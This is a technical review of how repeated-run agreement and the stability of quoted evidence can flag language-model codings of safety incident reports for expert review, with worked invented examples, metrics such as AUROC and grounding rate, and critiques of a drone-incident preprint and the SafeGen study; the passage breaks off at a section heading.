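# Repeated-run agreement and stable evidence as triggers for expert review of language-model extractions in safety analysis

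## Machine coding of safety reports and the need for a warning signal

Safety analysis is the study of accidents, near misses and other failures, with the aim of preventing more of them. Much of its raw material is free text, such as a nurse's account of a fall, a drone operator's account of a lost radio link, or a pharmacist's note on a wrong dose. To count and compare these accounts, analysts code them by assigning each one or more labels from a fixed list, such as "navigation failure" or "inadequate training". Some analysts now use a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives) to do the coding. The model makes mistakes that go unnoticed unless someone checks its codes, but checking all of them would bring back the manual work. Two signals may help an analyst decide which codes to check, without needing to know the correct code: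 whether the model gives the same code when run again on the same report, and whether it quotes the same passage in support.

The volume of reports explains the interest in machine coding. According to the World Health Organization's 2024 patient-safety figures, cited in *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture*, 60% of healthcare facilities take part in incident reporting systems, but their narrative notes still differ a good deal between institutions. Coding such material by hand is slow and partly subjective, and *LLM-Assisted Incident Coding for UAS Safety* (2026), a preprint on drone incidents, makes the same complaint about aviation. Analysts want different things from the text. Rango, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Based Approach for Coding Information from Free-Text*, had a model code where in the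 hospital a patient fell and what injury followed. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* describes a Swedish project that had 75,000 incident reports to draw on and used a model to decide whether a report concerned a medication error.

An *extraction* is one coded value or label that a language model draws from a text. For example, a model might read the invented drone report "The video link froze at 40 metres and the pilot climbed to regain it" and extract "communication failure", quoting "The video link froze" in support. The quoted passage is the *evidence span*. The drone preprint requires one for every label, and so does the German nursing-home system in *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care*, where experts reviewed each label beside verbatim excerpts from the notes. A quotation makes a single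 extraction quick to check, but it doesn't help with the thousands of extractions that nobody opens.

A single wrong code does little harm, but errors matter more when results are added across reports. The drone preprint derives rough measures of severity and likelihood from each incident's metadata, turns them into a risk score per factor, and adds the scores across incidents to find the dominant contributors. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 reports involve some factor. The model finds all 100, but also wrongly assigns the factor to 2% of the other 9,900 reports. The factor is then counted 298 times instead of 100 and outranks another with 250 real cases, even though the model is 98% accurate on this label. Evenly scattered errors mostly blur a ranking, but errors that consistently favor certain factors change the order. A model that misreads the same phrase in the same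 way every time will produce this second kind of error.

Headline accuracy can also hide this in another way. In the Swedish project, the model matched two pharmacists on 192 of 200 reports when classifying each as a medication error or not, but its accuracy on subcategories was 76.5%. A ranking of causes depends on those subcategories.

In most studies on this subject, an error is a disagreement with the answer the experts settled on, but experts do not always agree with each other. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, medical physicists who rated a model's root-cause analyses often differed on the exact score, though seldom by much.

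### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, the logit $y_i$, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

The model then draws a token at random with those probabilities. $T$ is the *temperature*, which users can set on many systems. A *run* is one independent answer to the same prompt and text. Suppose the choice between two codes depends on a single token and their logits differ by 1. The leading code then comes up in 73% of runs at $T=1$, in 88% at $T=0.5$, and in all of them as $T$ approaches zero. *Self-consistency*, the share of runs that give the same answer, therefore changes with temperature even when the text and the model stay the same.

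Any self-consistency figure depends on the temperature at which it was measured. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was noticeably less consistent than the older GPT-4 at the same temperature of 0.7. The paper also argues that agreement across runs is meaningful only if the model has room to vary, since at temperature zero an analyst cannot tell whether a code has strong support in the text or the decoder has collapsed onto one option. I see no real conflict between this argument and the usual advice to use a low temperature for annotation, which *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives as 0 to 0.3 for coding tasks.

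A low temperature suits the run that produces the code for the dataset, while testing how easily that code changes calls for a higher one. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family do not accept a temperature setting. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) therefore ran GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at 1 and its six other models at 0. Agreement figures from models run at different temperatures are not comparable.

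The variation often persists at temperature zero, even though the software then always takes the token with the highest logit and should produce the same text each time. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

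The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch whose size depends on the load, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When the engineers used routines that fix the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed does not prevent the variation, because the seed controls only the random draw.

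Multiple-choice tests give some indication of how much variation between runs affects an assigned code rather than free text. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero, and accuracy differed between runs by up to 15%. The answers were much more stable than the wording. On European history questions with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 81.2% of questions but produced identical text for only 9.1%. Shorter outputs were also more stable, which favours asking for a label and a quotation.

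In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) examined where the leftover variation arises by running the same sequences through a small Qwen model, first alone and then in a batch of 32. They compared the top token at 32,640 steps. It changed at 62 steps, and in every case the two leading logits were within 0.05 of each other, which by the formula above is a preference of about 51 to 49. No step flipped with a gap as large as 0.4, which corresponds to a 60 to 40 preference. The disturbance is eight times larger in bfloat16, a coarser number format, so the exact limit depends on the set-up, but ten identical answers at temperature zero still give little more information than one.

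Self-consistency in the strict sense requires the prompt's wording to stay fixed, so rewording the prompt is a separate test. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) distinguishes the two and scores similarity across five phrasings of a question as "reproducibility".

### From majority vote to confidence score

The term "self-consistency" comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. To get better answers to reasoning problems, they prompted a model to write out its reasoning, sampled 40 outputs and kept the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach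 the same answer more often than incorrect ones.

That is a claim about which answer to pick for a given question. Using the vote share as a warning signal requires a different claim, that questions with a high vote share are more often answered correctly. The accuracy gain doesn't establish this. At 74.4% accuracy, the majority answer was still wrong on about a quarter of the problems, and the accuracy would be the same whether those wrong majorities were narrow or unanimous. If they were all unanimous, voting would have improved accuracy by the same amount, but the vote share would have flagged none of the remaining errors.

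Wang and colleagues briefly examined the second claim. They plotted agreement against accuracy on GSM8K, found a strong correlation, and suggested that low agreement could signal low confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, lists later uses of this idea: sending hard questions to a more expensive model, deciding how many samples to draw, and declining to answer. Semantic entropy, a related method, extends self-consistency to free text by grouping answers with the same meaning. Ding describes self-consistency as a way to raise accuracy that was never introduced as a calibrated measure of confidence. This is slightly unfair to the 2022 paper, but one plot on one maths benchmark is weak evidence for these later uses.

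Coding also differs from arithmetic in how many wrong answers are possible. Mistaken runs on a maths problem can give many different answers, but a code that is either present or absent has only one wrong value. Mistaken runs on such a code must therefore agree with each other, and the share of runs giving the most common answer can never drop below half.

### Passing some cases and deferring the rest

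*Selective prediction* means accepting a model's output on some cases and withholding it on others. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on the best trade-off between errors and rejections. In safety coding, an extraction gets a *flag* when its signal falls below a threshold, and an expert reviews it. The rest form the *passed set*, which enters the analysis unreviewed.

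Here are 100 invented extractions, each the majority code of five runs. The rule is to flag anything short of unanimity.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Passed | 8 | 67 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *capture rate* is the share of all wrong extractions that the rule flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The *precision* of the flags is the share of flagged extractions that are wrong, here 12 of 25, or 48%, so about half of the expert's reviews confirm correct codes. The *error rate of the passed set* is the share of unflagged extractions that are wrong, here 8 of 75, or 10.7%, compared with 20% with no review. Researchers call this error rate selective risk and the share of cases passed (75% here) coverage.

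Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If the capture rate stays at 60% and the same share of correct codes is flagged (13 of 80), but errors drop from 20 to 2 in every 100 extractions, precision falls from 48% to 7%. A flagging rule that looks efficient on a weak model may therefore produce more false alarms than experts will tolerate on a strong one.

All these figures depend on one threshold. Judging the signal itself requires splitting the 25 flagged cases by level of agreement. Four of five runs agreed in 15 cases, of which 6 were wrong, and three of five agreed in the other 10, of which 6 were also wrong. *AUROC* is the probability that the signal ranks a random correct extraction above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The 80 correct and 20 wrong extractions form 1,600 pairs, and the total score across them is 1,165, so the AUROC is 0.73, compared with 0.5 for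 chance.

The *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate of the passed set against coverage as the threshold moves. If everything passes, the error rate is 20%. Flagging only the three-of-five cases lowers it to 15.6% (14 of 90), and flagging the four-of-five cases too lowers it to 10.7%. The curve stops there because the remaining 75 extractions are unanimous and all have the same score, so no threshold can separate the 8 wrong ones from the 67 right ones. Wrong answers that the model repeats in all or nearly all runs are called *consistent errors*. The area under the curve, *AURC*, summarizes the curve in one number, with lower being better. If the curve is treated as flat across the unanimous extractions, AURC here is about 0.12, compared with 0.20 for flagging at random and 0.02 for a perfect ordering.

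*Calibration* is about whether the score matches the actual frequency of correct answers. Its usual measure, expected calibration error, groups cases by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

In the example, unanimous cases score 1.0 and are right 89% of the time, four-of-five cases score 0.8 and are right 60% of the time, and three-of-five cases score 0.6 and are right 40% of the time. The expected calibration error is 0.13. An analyst could reduce it to zero on these data by replacing each score with the observed accuracy, but the same 25 cases would still go to the expert. Calibration therefore matters much more for stating how much error remains than for choosing which cases to check.

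For deferral, the operating points on the curve matter more than AUROC, as *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) argues. On a set of science questions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one score let 0.9% of the questions through at an error rate of 10%, and another let through 46.3%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting an error rate from fewer than 50 accepted cases, and even the 8 in 75 above is compatible with a true rate from roughly 5% to 20%. The threshold then depends on how many hours experts have for review and how much harm a missed error would do.

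An *omission* is a mistake in which the model fails to extract an item the text supports. If no run extracts the item, it never enters the table and has no score, so no threshold can flag it.

The score can also come from sources other than repeated sampling. Token probabilities are available from a single run where the provider exposes them, but Microsoft's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident*, lists them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. Stated confidence is the model's rating of its answer, say from 0 to 100, and requires only one extra line in the prompt. Disagreement between different models can expose an error that one model repeats in every run, if the others do not share it.

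## How the two signals are computed on an incident report

*LLM-Assisted Incident Coding for UAS Safety*, the preprint on drone (unmanned aircraft system, or UAS) incidents, uses both signals in a single procedure. Its sole author, Youla Yang of Indiana University Bloomington, posted it in February 2026 without peer review. The preprint describes the steps clearly enough to reproduce but contains almost no measurements of how well they work.

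### The drone-incident framework

Yang collected public incident reports and occurrence records from regulators and safety reporting systems. Each has a free-text narrative, and some have metadata such as mission type and outcome severity. Yang masked details that could identify an operator, a place or an aircraft, and dropped narratives that were empty, very short or incomplete.

The labels come from a fixed taxonomy with four groups of factors:

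- Human factors, such as decision-making, situational awareness, training and workload.
- System and avionics factors, such as navigation, communication, sensing, control and propulsion.
- Environmental conditions, such as weather, visibility, terrain and electromagnetic interference.
- Procedural and organizational factors, such as operating procedures, supervision and coordination.

Because the model chooses labels from a fixed list, the software can compute agreement between runs by checking whether the labels are identical. If the model could choose its own labels, one run might write "lost video" and another "link failure", and someone would have to decide whether the two runs agree.

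The prompt lists the allowed categories and requires structured output that pairs each factor with a verbatim evidence span. Yang then runs the same prompt several times on the same narrative with different random seeds. The preprint does not report the model or the temperature, though any self-consistency figure depends on them.

Yang checks the output in three ways. For self-consistency, Yang counts how often each factor appears across the runs and treats factors that appear only sporadically as potentially unstable. For evidence stability, Yang measures the word-level overlap between the passages that different runs quote for the same factor. Yang also compares the model's factors with expert labels on a hand-coded subset of the narratives. This comparison can show whether the two signals are useful, but it can't flag a new report, which has no expert labels yet.

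The preprint says only that the expert comparison used standard agreement metrics, and the choice of metric matters a lot. Suppose an expert and a model each assign "inadequate training" to 10 of 100 reports, but pick the same report only 5 times. They agree on 90 of the 100 reports, mostly because 85 of them lack the factor according to both. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement $P_e$ that two coders would reach by chance if they used the label at these rates:

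$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

Human experts can also show high raw agreement with a low kappa. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026), three aviation reviewers annotated US accident narratives. They agreed on whether a narrative contained any "event" in 94.4% of the 232 narratives that could be compared, but kappa (Fleiss' version, for more than two coders) was only 0.05. Nearly every narrative contains an event, so the reviewers would have agreed most of the time by chance.

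Yang's only results table covers two simple baselines. The first assigns a factor when the factor's name appears in the narrative. It scores 0.00 on every measure, presumably because pilots rarely use terms like "situational awareness" in their reports. The second, TF-IDF, weights each word by its frequency in the report and its rarity in other reports, then feeds the weights to a separate linear classifier for each factor. It found 51% of the labels (recall), and 65% of the labels it assigned were correct (precision). Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.57 when pooled over all labels (micro-F1) but 0.08 when averaged over factors with equal weight (macro-F1). With 20 factors, for example, a classifier that scored 0.8 on two common factors and zero on the other 18 would have a macro-F1 of 0.08.

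The table has no row for the language model. The preprint also omits the number of narratives, the number of runs, the threshold for expert review, and any figures for self-consistency, evidence stability or agreement with experts. Its abstract claims a substantial reduction in manual coding effort and strong alignment with expert judgment, but the preprint gives no figures to support either claim.

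The remaining observations are qualitative. Yang reports that common factors, such as decision-making errors and system malfunctions, were highly consistent across runs, especially where the narrative stated them outright. Factors in complicated chains of events varied more, and the model disagreed with experts more often about organizational causes, which reports tend to leave implicit. These observations are plausible, but a model that assigned "decision-making" to every report regardless of its content would also look highly consistent on that factor. The preprint has no test that could distinguish this from consistency based on the narrative.

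Yang also found substantial overlap between the passages quoted for the same factor and concluded that the model relies on stable cues in the text instead of inventing support. This doesn't follow, since a model can quote the same irrelevant sentence in every run.

Each entry in the bibliography needs checking before anyone cites it. For example, one entry lists "Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Large Language Models" as a 2024 paper by L. Zhang. The paper with nearly that title is *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026), by Kim, Nakyeong Yang (not Youla Yang) and colleagues.

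### Two formulas and ten runs

The preprint describes both signals in words only. The formulas below are the simplest ones that fit the description. If $k_f$ of $n$ runs contain factor $f$, its self-consistency is

$$C_f = \frac{k_f}{n}$$

For evidence stability, let $E_i$ be the set of distinct words that run $i$ quotes in support of $f$. The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in either, so it runs from 0 (no word in common) to 1 (the same words). Evidence stability is the average overlap over all pairs of runs that contain the factor:

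$$S_f = \frac{2}{k_f(k_f-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|E_i \cap E_j|}{|E_i \cup E_j|}$$

$S_f$ is undefined with fewer than two such runs, because there is no pair to compare. It shouldn't default to 0 or 1, since we can't tell from a single run whether the quotation would change in another.

Real drone reports are often about airspace. NASA publishes summaries of reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System, and they include a hobbyist who flew in controlled airspace without authorization and a pilot who flew near emergency responders. The following narrative is invented and has more going on, so that it can support several factors:

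> We were on the last of nine roofs when the pilot launched with the battery at 40 percent. The video link froze for several seconds and the pilot lost sight of the aircraft. He pressed return to home, but the drone drifted into a mast. The spotter had left to move the van. Nobody had briefed the spotter on his duties.

Suppose an analyst runs the same prompt on it ten times. Wang and colleagues suggest five or ten outputs as a starting point, though for majority voting and not for flagging. The invented results are:

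| Factor | Runs | $C_f$ | Passages quoted | $S_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication failure | 10 | 1.0 | "The video link froze for several seconds" (7 runs); "The video link froze" (3) | 0.80 |
| Poor coordination | 9 | 0.9 | "The spotter had left to move the van" (5); "Nobody had briefed the spotter on his duties" (4) | 0.58 |
| Decision-making error | 4 | 0.4 | "launched with the battery at 40 percent" (3); the same with "the pilot" in front (1) | 0.94 |
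| Inadequate training | 3 | 0.3 | "Nobody had briefed the spotter on his duties"; "the pilot lost sight of the aircraft"; "He pressed return to home" (1 each) | 0.03 |
| Propulsion failure | 1 | 0.1 | "the drone drifted into a mast" | undefined |

For communication failure, seven of the ten runs give the same seven-word quotation, and the other three give the same four-word part of it. The ten runs form 45 pairs. In 24 of them (21 among the seven long quotations and 3 among the three short ones), the quotations are identical and the pair scores 1. Each of the other 21 pairs has one long and one short quotation and scores 4/7, because they share four of the seven words. The scores add up to 24 + 12 = 36, so the average is 36/45 = 0.80.

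For poor coordination, nine runs form 36 pairs. The 16 pairs with identical quotations score 1. The other 20 pairs compare two different sentences, which share three of their 12 distinct words ("the", "spotter" and "had"), so each pair scores 3/12, or 0.25. The scores add up to 21, so the average is 21/36, or 0.58.

With an illustrative cutoff of 0.7 between high and low on both signals, the first four factors cover the four possible combinations.

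Both signals are high for communication failure. The narrative explicitly describes the link freezing, and every run cites the same words. This extraction is the natural candidate for the passed set, but it could still be a consistent error, for example if the coding manual limits "communication failure" to lost control links and counts frozen video as a sensing problem.

*High self-consistency, low stability (poor coordination).* Nearly every run assigns the factor, but the runs quote different passages. Here the variation is harmless because the spotter's absence and the missing briefing both support the label. The same scores would appear if the model tended to assign the label by default and then picked whichever sentence looked closest. An expert can quickly tell these cases apart by reading the two quotations.

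*Low self-consistency, high stability (decision-making error).* All four runs that assign the factor cite the low battery as evidence, but it is unclear from the narrative whether launching at 40% counts as an error. An expert can decide this once and add the answer to the coding manual, which would help with every other report that mentions a low battery at launch. The stability score $S_f$ of 0.94 is based on only these four runs, because the six runs without the factor have no quotation to compare.

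Both signals are low for the label "inadequate training". Three runs assign the label, but each gives a different reason, and none of the reasons mentions training. This looks like guesswork, and an expert would probably delete the label. The scores in this example are invented, so they can't show whether such patterns predict errors in practice.

The crew were on their ninth roof of the day, which an expert might code as workload. No run extracted this, so it has no row in the table and no score.

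#### Which factors count as uncertain

The first signal, self-consistency, is 0.1 for propulsion failure in the table, but nine of the ten runs agree that the failure is absent. An analyst could therefore describe the result as very uncertain or as almost settled.

One rule is to flag every factor that appears in at least one run and has $C_f$ below 0.7. This fits Yang's treatment of sporadic factors, and under it the expert reviews decision-making error, inadequate training and propulsion failure. Another rule is to code each factor by majority vote and flag it only if the majority, the larger of $C_f$ and $1 - C_f$, is below 0.7. This rule flags only decision-making error, which has a majority of 0.6. Inadequate training (0.7) and propulsion failure (0.9) are left out of the dataset without review because most runs did not extract them.

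Flagging every factor that appears in only some runs takes more review time than the majority rule, and the time grows with the number of runs because each extra run is another chance for a stray label to appear. The majority rule discards labels that appear in only a minority of runs, and a few of those will be correct. Studies that report a "self-consistency threshold" without specifying which rule was used are therefore hard to compare. In safety work, missing a cause usually matters more than spending extra review time, so there is a case for flagging every sporadic label for the most serious factors and using the majority rule for the rest.

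Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of $C_f$. A factor that the model would assign in 70% of runs over the long term has about a 15% chance of appearing in nine or ten of the ten runs. The problem is worse for evidence stability when $k_f$ is small. For example, the score for inadequate training is based on three pairs.

### Where span overlap goes wrong

Evidence stability is less reliable than run agreement. Counting the runs that gave a label is hard to get wrong, but evidence stability is measured by word overlap, which can be high for largely unrelated passages and low for passages that make the same point.

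#### Long quotations

If the model quotes the whole narrative every time, evidence stability is always 1 and therefore uninformative. Less extreme cases are easier to miss. Suppose two runs each quote 40 distinct words. They share 35 words of background, and the remaining 5 words in each run name different causes. The overlap is 35/45, or 0.78, which counts as high.

Differences in length can also lower the score. If one run quotes four words and another quotes the 40-word passage around them, the overlap is 4/40, or 0.1, even though both quotations include the same phrase. Dividing by the size of the smaller set would raise this to 1 but would favor long quotations even more, because a long enough quotation contains almost the whole report. It is simpler to ask the model for the shortest passage that supports the factor and to set a word limit. Recording each quotation's length next to the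 score makes the remaining cases visible.

#### The same words in different places

The score compares sets of words, so it does not reflect word order or where a sentence appears in the report. "The spotter warned the pilot" and "The pilot warned the spotter" contain the same four distinct words and score 1. Two identical sentences from different parts of a report also score 1, such as "The pilot lost sight of the aircraft" once at launch and once just before the crash. Common words also create some overlap between unrelated passages, which is why the two earlier sentences about the spotter scored 0.25 instead of 0.

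Character positions solve most of this. The software finds where each quotation starts and ends in the narrative, and then divides the number of characters that two quotations share by the number that either covers. "The video link froze" covers 20 characters, and "The video link froze for several seconds" covers 40, so their overlap is 0.5. The two sentences about the spotter share no characters, so their overlap is 0. On the invented data, this changes the scores as follows:

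| Factor | Word overlap | Position overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Communication failure | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Poor coordination | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Decision-making error | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Inadequate training | 0.03 | 0.00 |

If the quoted sentence occurs twice in the report, a search returns the position of the first match, even if the model quoted the second. Numbering the sentences in the prompt and asking for the number with the quotation removes the ambiguity.

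#### Two passages that are both valid

Better positions lower the coordination score even though the evidence is sound. The formula assumes that each factor has one correct passage. Safety reports often break this assumption, because a factor may have several supporting passages and one passage may support several factors. Nanyonga and colleagues allowed for both in their expert annotations.

Asking the model for every supporting passage, instead of the best one, helps if it returns them all. Two runs that each return both sentences about the spotter have an overlap of 1. But the overlap still drops whenever one run stops after the first passage it finds.

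The average also describes this situation poorly. If ten runs split evenly between two unrelated passages, 20 of the 45 pairs match and the position score is 0.44, so a threshold of 0.4 would not catch the split. Ten quotations that all overlap a little could produce the same score. It is more informative to group the quotations by location and tell the expert, for example, that five runs quoted the fourth sentence and four quoted the fifth. The expert can then judge whether the model found two good reasons for its answer or none.

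#### Quotations that the report doesn't contain

Models sometimes paraphrase when the prompt asks for a verbatim quotation. Suppose one run returns "The video feed froze for a few seconds". This sentence and the original share five of their ten distinct words, so the score is 0.5 and the evidence looks unstable, although only the wording has changed. If every run returned the same paraphrase, the score would be 1 even though the sentence appears nowhere in the report.

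The remedy is to search for each quotation in the narrative before computing any overlap. Nanyonga and colleagues turn this check into a grounding rate:

$$\text{Grounding rate} = \frac{N_{\text{exact}}}{N_{\text{evidence}}} \times 100$$

Here $N_{\text{evidence}}$ is the number of quotations the model returned, and $N_{\text{exact}}$ is the number that occur word for word in the source. They leave the rate undefined when the model returns no quotations. They tested SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 narratives from the US National Transportation Safety Board. 54% of its quotations were verbatim when the prompt included four fixed worked examples, and 59% were when the four examples were chosen for their similarity to the narrative. Both prompts asked for verbatim copies. A larger model may well do better, but these rates are too low to justify assuming that the instruction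 worked.

An exact search can also fail for trivial reasons, such as a line break, a curly apostrophe or a different hyphen. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), which used language models to extract factual statements from criminal-court opinions, reports occasional invented text, particularly around special characters and uncommon legal terms. To remove trivial mismatches, the software normalizes the narrative and the quotation to the same case, spacing and punctuation before it searches. Normalization shouldn't go much further. Some text-cleaning routines delete common words, often including "not", and would then treat "the alarm did not sound" and "the alarm did sound" as the same quotation. Numbers and units should also stay unchanged.

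A looser match would accept more paraphrases, but it can make the evidence look much better than it is. *ConstructCIE* (2026), a dataset of construction accident narratives, scored models on both keywords and exact extraction. For behavioural factors, Qwen3.5-27B reached an F1 of 76.1% on keywords and 38.6% on exact matches. The model often got the gist of the cause, but an analyst who relied on the keyword score would overestimate how often it extracted the right passage.

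The software also needs a rule for quotations that the search doesn't find in the report. If it drops them, evidence stability can rise, because only the quotations it found are scored. For example, if five of ten runs quote the same real sentence and the other five invent different ones, dropping the invented quotations gives a score of 1. A separate flag for any factor with a failed quotation avoids this, and is useful even when the analyst makes only one run.

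#### Real, stable and irrelevant

A quotation can pass the exact search and stay in the same place in all ten runs without supporting the factor. Nanyonga and colleagues make this point repeatedly, and they did not score relevance. Their rules for human annotators show what a relevance check would involve. Annotators may not conclude that a condition contributed to the accident just because the narrative mentions it, or that one event caused another just because it came first. They may not code a technical problem as present if the report says it was absent, and they must distinguish damage caused by the crash from faults that existed before it.

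In the invented report, "the drone drifted into a mast" could pass every mechanical check as evidence for propulsion failure, because the sentence appears in the report and all ten runs might have quoted it. But wind or a navigation error would also make the drone drift, so the sentence doesn't support one cause over the others. To detect this, a person or some other system has to read the quotation against the definition of the factor.

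### Agreement that selects an answer

Safety engineering also uses repeated runs of the same prompt for a different purpose. In *SafeGen*, Tan, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 read the design and safety documents of a motor-control chip and list its specifications, meaning the behaviours engineers can verify. They used the list to judge which hardware faults are dangerous.

The researchers ran the same prompt 15 times. Each run produced a list of specifications and the model's own rating, from 0 to 1, of the list's completeness. An embedding model then turned each list into a vector, so that lists with similar meanings had similar vectors. Clustering software grouped the lists with a similarity above 0.95 and found four clusters, of 10, 2, 2 and 1 runs. From the largest cluster, the researchers kept the list with the highest completeness rating, which had 70 specifications, and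 did not use the other 14 lists.

Tan and colleagues use agreement to select an answer, not to decide when to call an expert. They describe agreement among ten of 15 runs as strong convergence, although that share, 0.67, would fall below the illustrative threshold of 0.7 used for the drone report. This makes sense for their purpose, because they needed one list to continue with. A reviewer would be more interested in the five runs outside the cluster, which may contain a safety requirement that the chosen list lacks. Tan and colleagues could have used the same 15 lists to flag specifications for review by matching them across runs, computing $C_f$ for each, and showing an engineer those that only some runs found.

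Comparing whole lists can also miss important differences. Two lists of 70 specifications that are identical except for one missing item probably have very similar vectors, so they may be put in the same cluster even if the missing item is the most important one.

The importance scores show a similar pattern. The model rated each specification from 0 (negligible) to 4 (system-critical failure) in 30 separate rounds, and the researchers kept the median. All standard deviations were below 1, which they call high consistency, but that is a lenient test on a five-point scale. If 25 rounds gave a specification a 3 and 5 rounds gave it a 1, the standard deviation would be only about 0.75, and the median of 3 would not show that any round gave a lower score.

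SafeGen as a whole did reasonably well, detecting 80.6% of the stuck-at faults (a signal frozen at 0 or 1) and 82.6% of the bridging faults (two wires shorted together) that a full simulation of the motor had found. But the paper doesn't compare SafeGen with a single run, or the 70 specifications with a list written by an engineer. The results therefore don't show whether taking the largest cluster improved anything.

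Agreement can also decide when to stop sampling. Kim and colleagues describe an existing rule that counts the votes for the leading answer, $v_1$, and the runner-up, $v_2$, and stops once the leader is likely to stay ahead:

$$P = 1 - I_{1/2}(v_1 + 1,\; v_2 + 1)$$

$I$ is the regularized incomplete beta function, which standard statistics software can compute. After four identical answers, $P$ is 0.97. Kim and colleagues add a weight for the model's confidence, measured by its token probabilities. On the GSM8K maths problems with a small Gemma model, they report using up to 70% less computation than ordinary self-consistency, at about the same accuracy.

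Such a rule stops too early for flagging, because it determines only which answer leads, and a flag depends on the size of the lead. A factor that the model assigns in 70% of runs will appear in all of the first four runs about a quarter of the time. The rule would then stop with a self-consistency of 1, and the factor would not be flagged.

Other researchers pool the runs, keeping everything that appears in any of them. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) applies this to a hazard analysis that aims to find every unsafe control action, where missing one is the serious mistake. Without a validation step, precision and F1 fell steadily as the number of extraction queries grew from one to four. On the drone report, pooling would keep all five factors, including the propulsion failure that appeared in only one run. Majority voting would keep only communication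 failure and poor coordination. With flagging, an expert reviews the doubtful entries in the pooled list, and can keep the low battery if they consider it an error and drop the propulsion failure if they don't consider it one.

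## What repeated sampling can and cannot reveal in theory

Suppose a model labels a certain drone report "communication failure" in 70% of runs over the long term. An analyst who runs the prompt five times gets a rough estimate of that rate, and one who runs it 50 times gets a better one. But the rate only describes how the model answers this prompt, so a more precise estimate adds no information about whether the label is right for the incident.

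### What more runs measure

If the model gives an answer with long-run probability $c$, and the $K$ runs are independent, the observed share of runs with that answer has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{K}}$$

| Long-run share $c$ | 5 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

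Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The analyst doesn't know $c$ and has to use the observed share in its place. This fails when all the runs agree, because the formula then gives an error of zero. Five unanimous runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run share as low as 0.55. For 20 unanimous runs the limit is 0.86, and for 50 it is 0.94.

Suppose the model gives the same wrong label with probability 0.98 per run, and the analyst flags any label on which fewer than four of five runs agree. This error is flagged only if at least two of the five runs give a different label, which happens about 0.4% of the time. With 20 runs and the same 80% rule, at least five runs must differ, which happens about 0.004% of the time, so the extra runs make the error about a hundred times less likely to reach an expert.

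More runs do help with errors that the model makes less regularly. The table shows how often the 80% rule flags a wrong label on a code that is either present or absent:

| Probability of the wrong label per run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 58% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% |
| 0.98 | 0.4% | 0.004% |

With few runs, the rule misses many unstable errors and catches a few stable ones by chance. As the number of runs grows, it catches nearly every error below the threshold and almost none well above it.

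A stricter rule doesn't solve this problem. If any disagreement among 20 runs triggers a review, the rule flags 33% of the labels that the model gives with probability 0.98, whether they are right or wrong. Both kinds produce the same pattern of votes, so no rule based on votes alone can separate them.

### Factors that no run extracts

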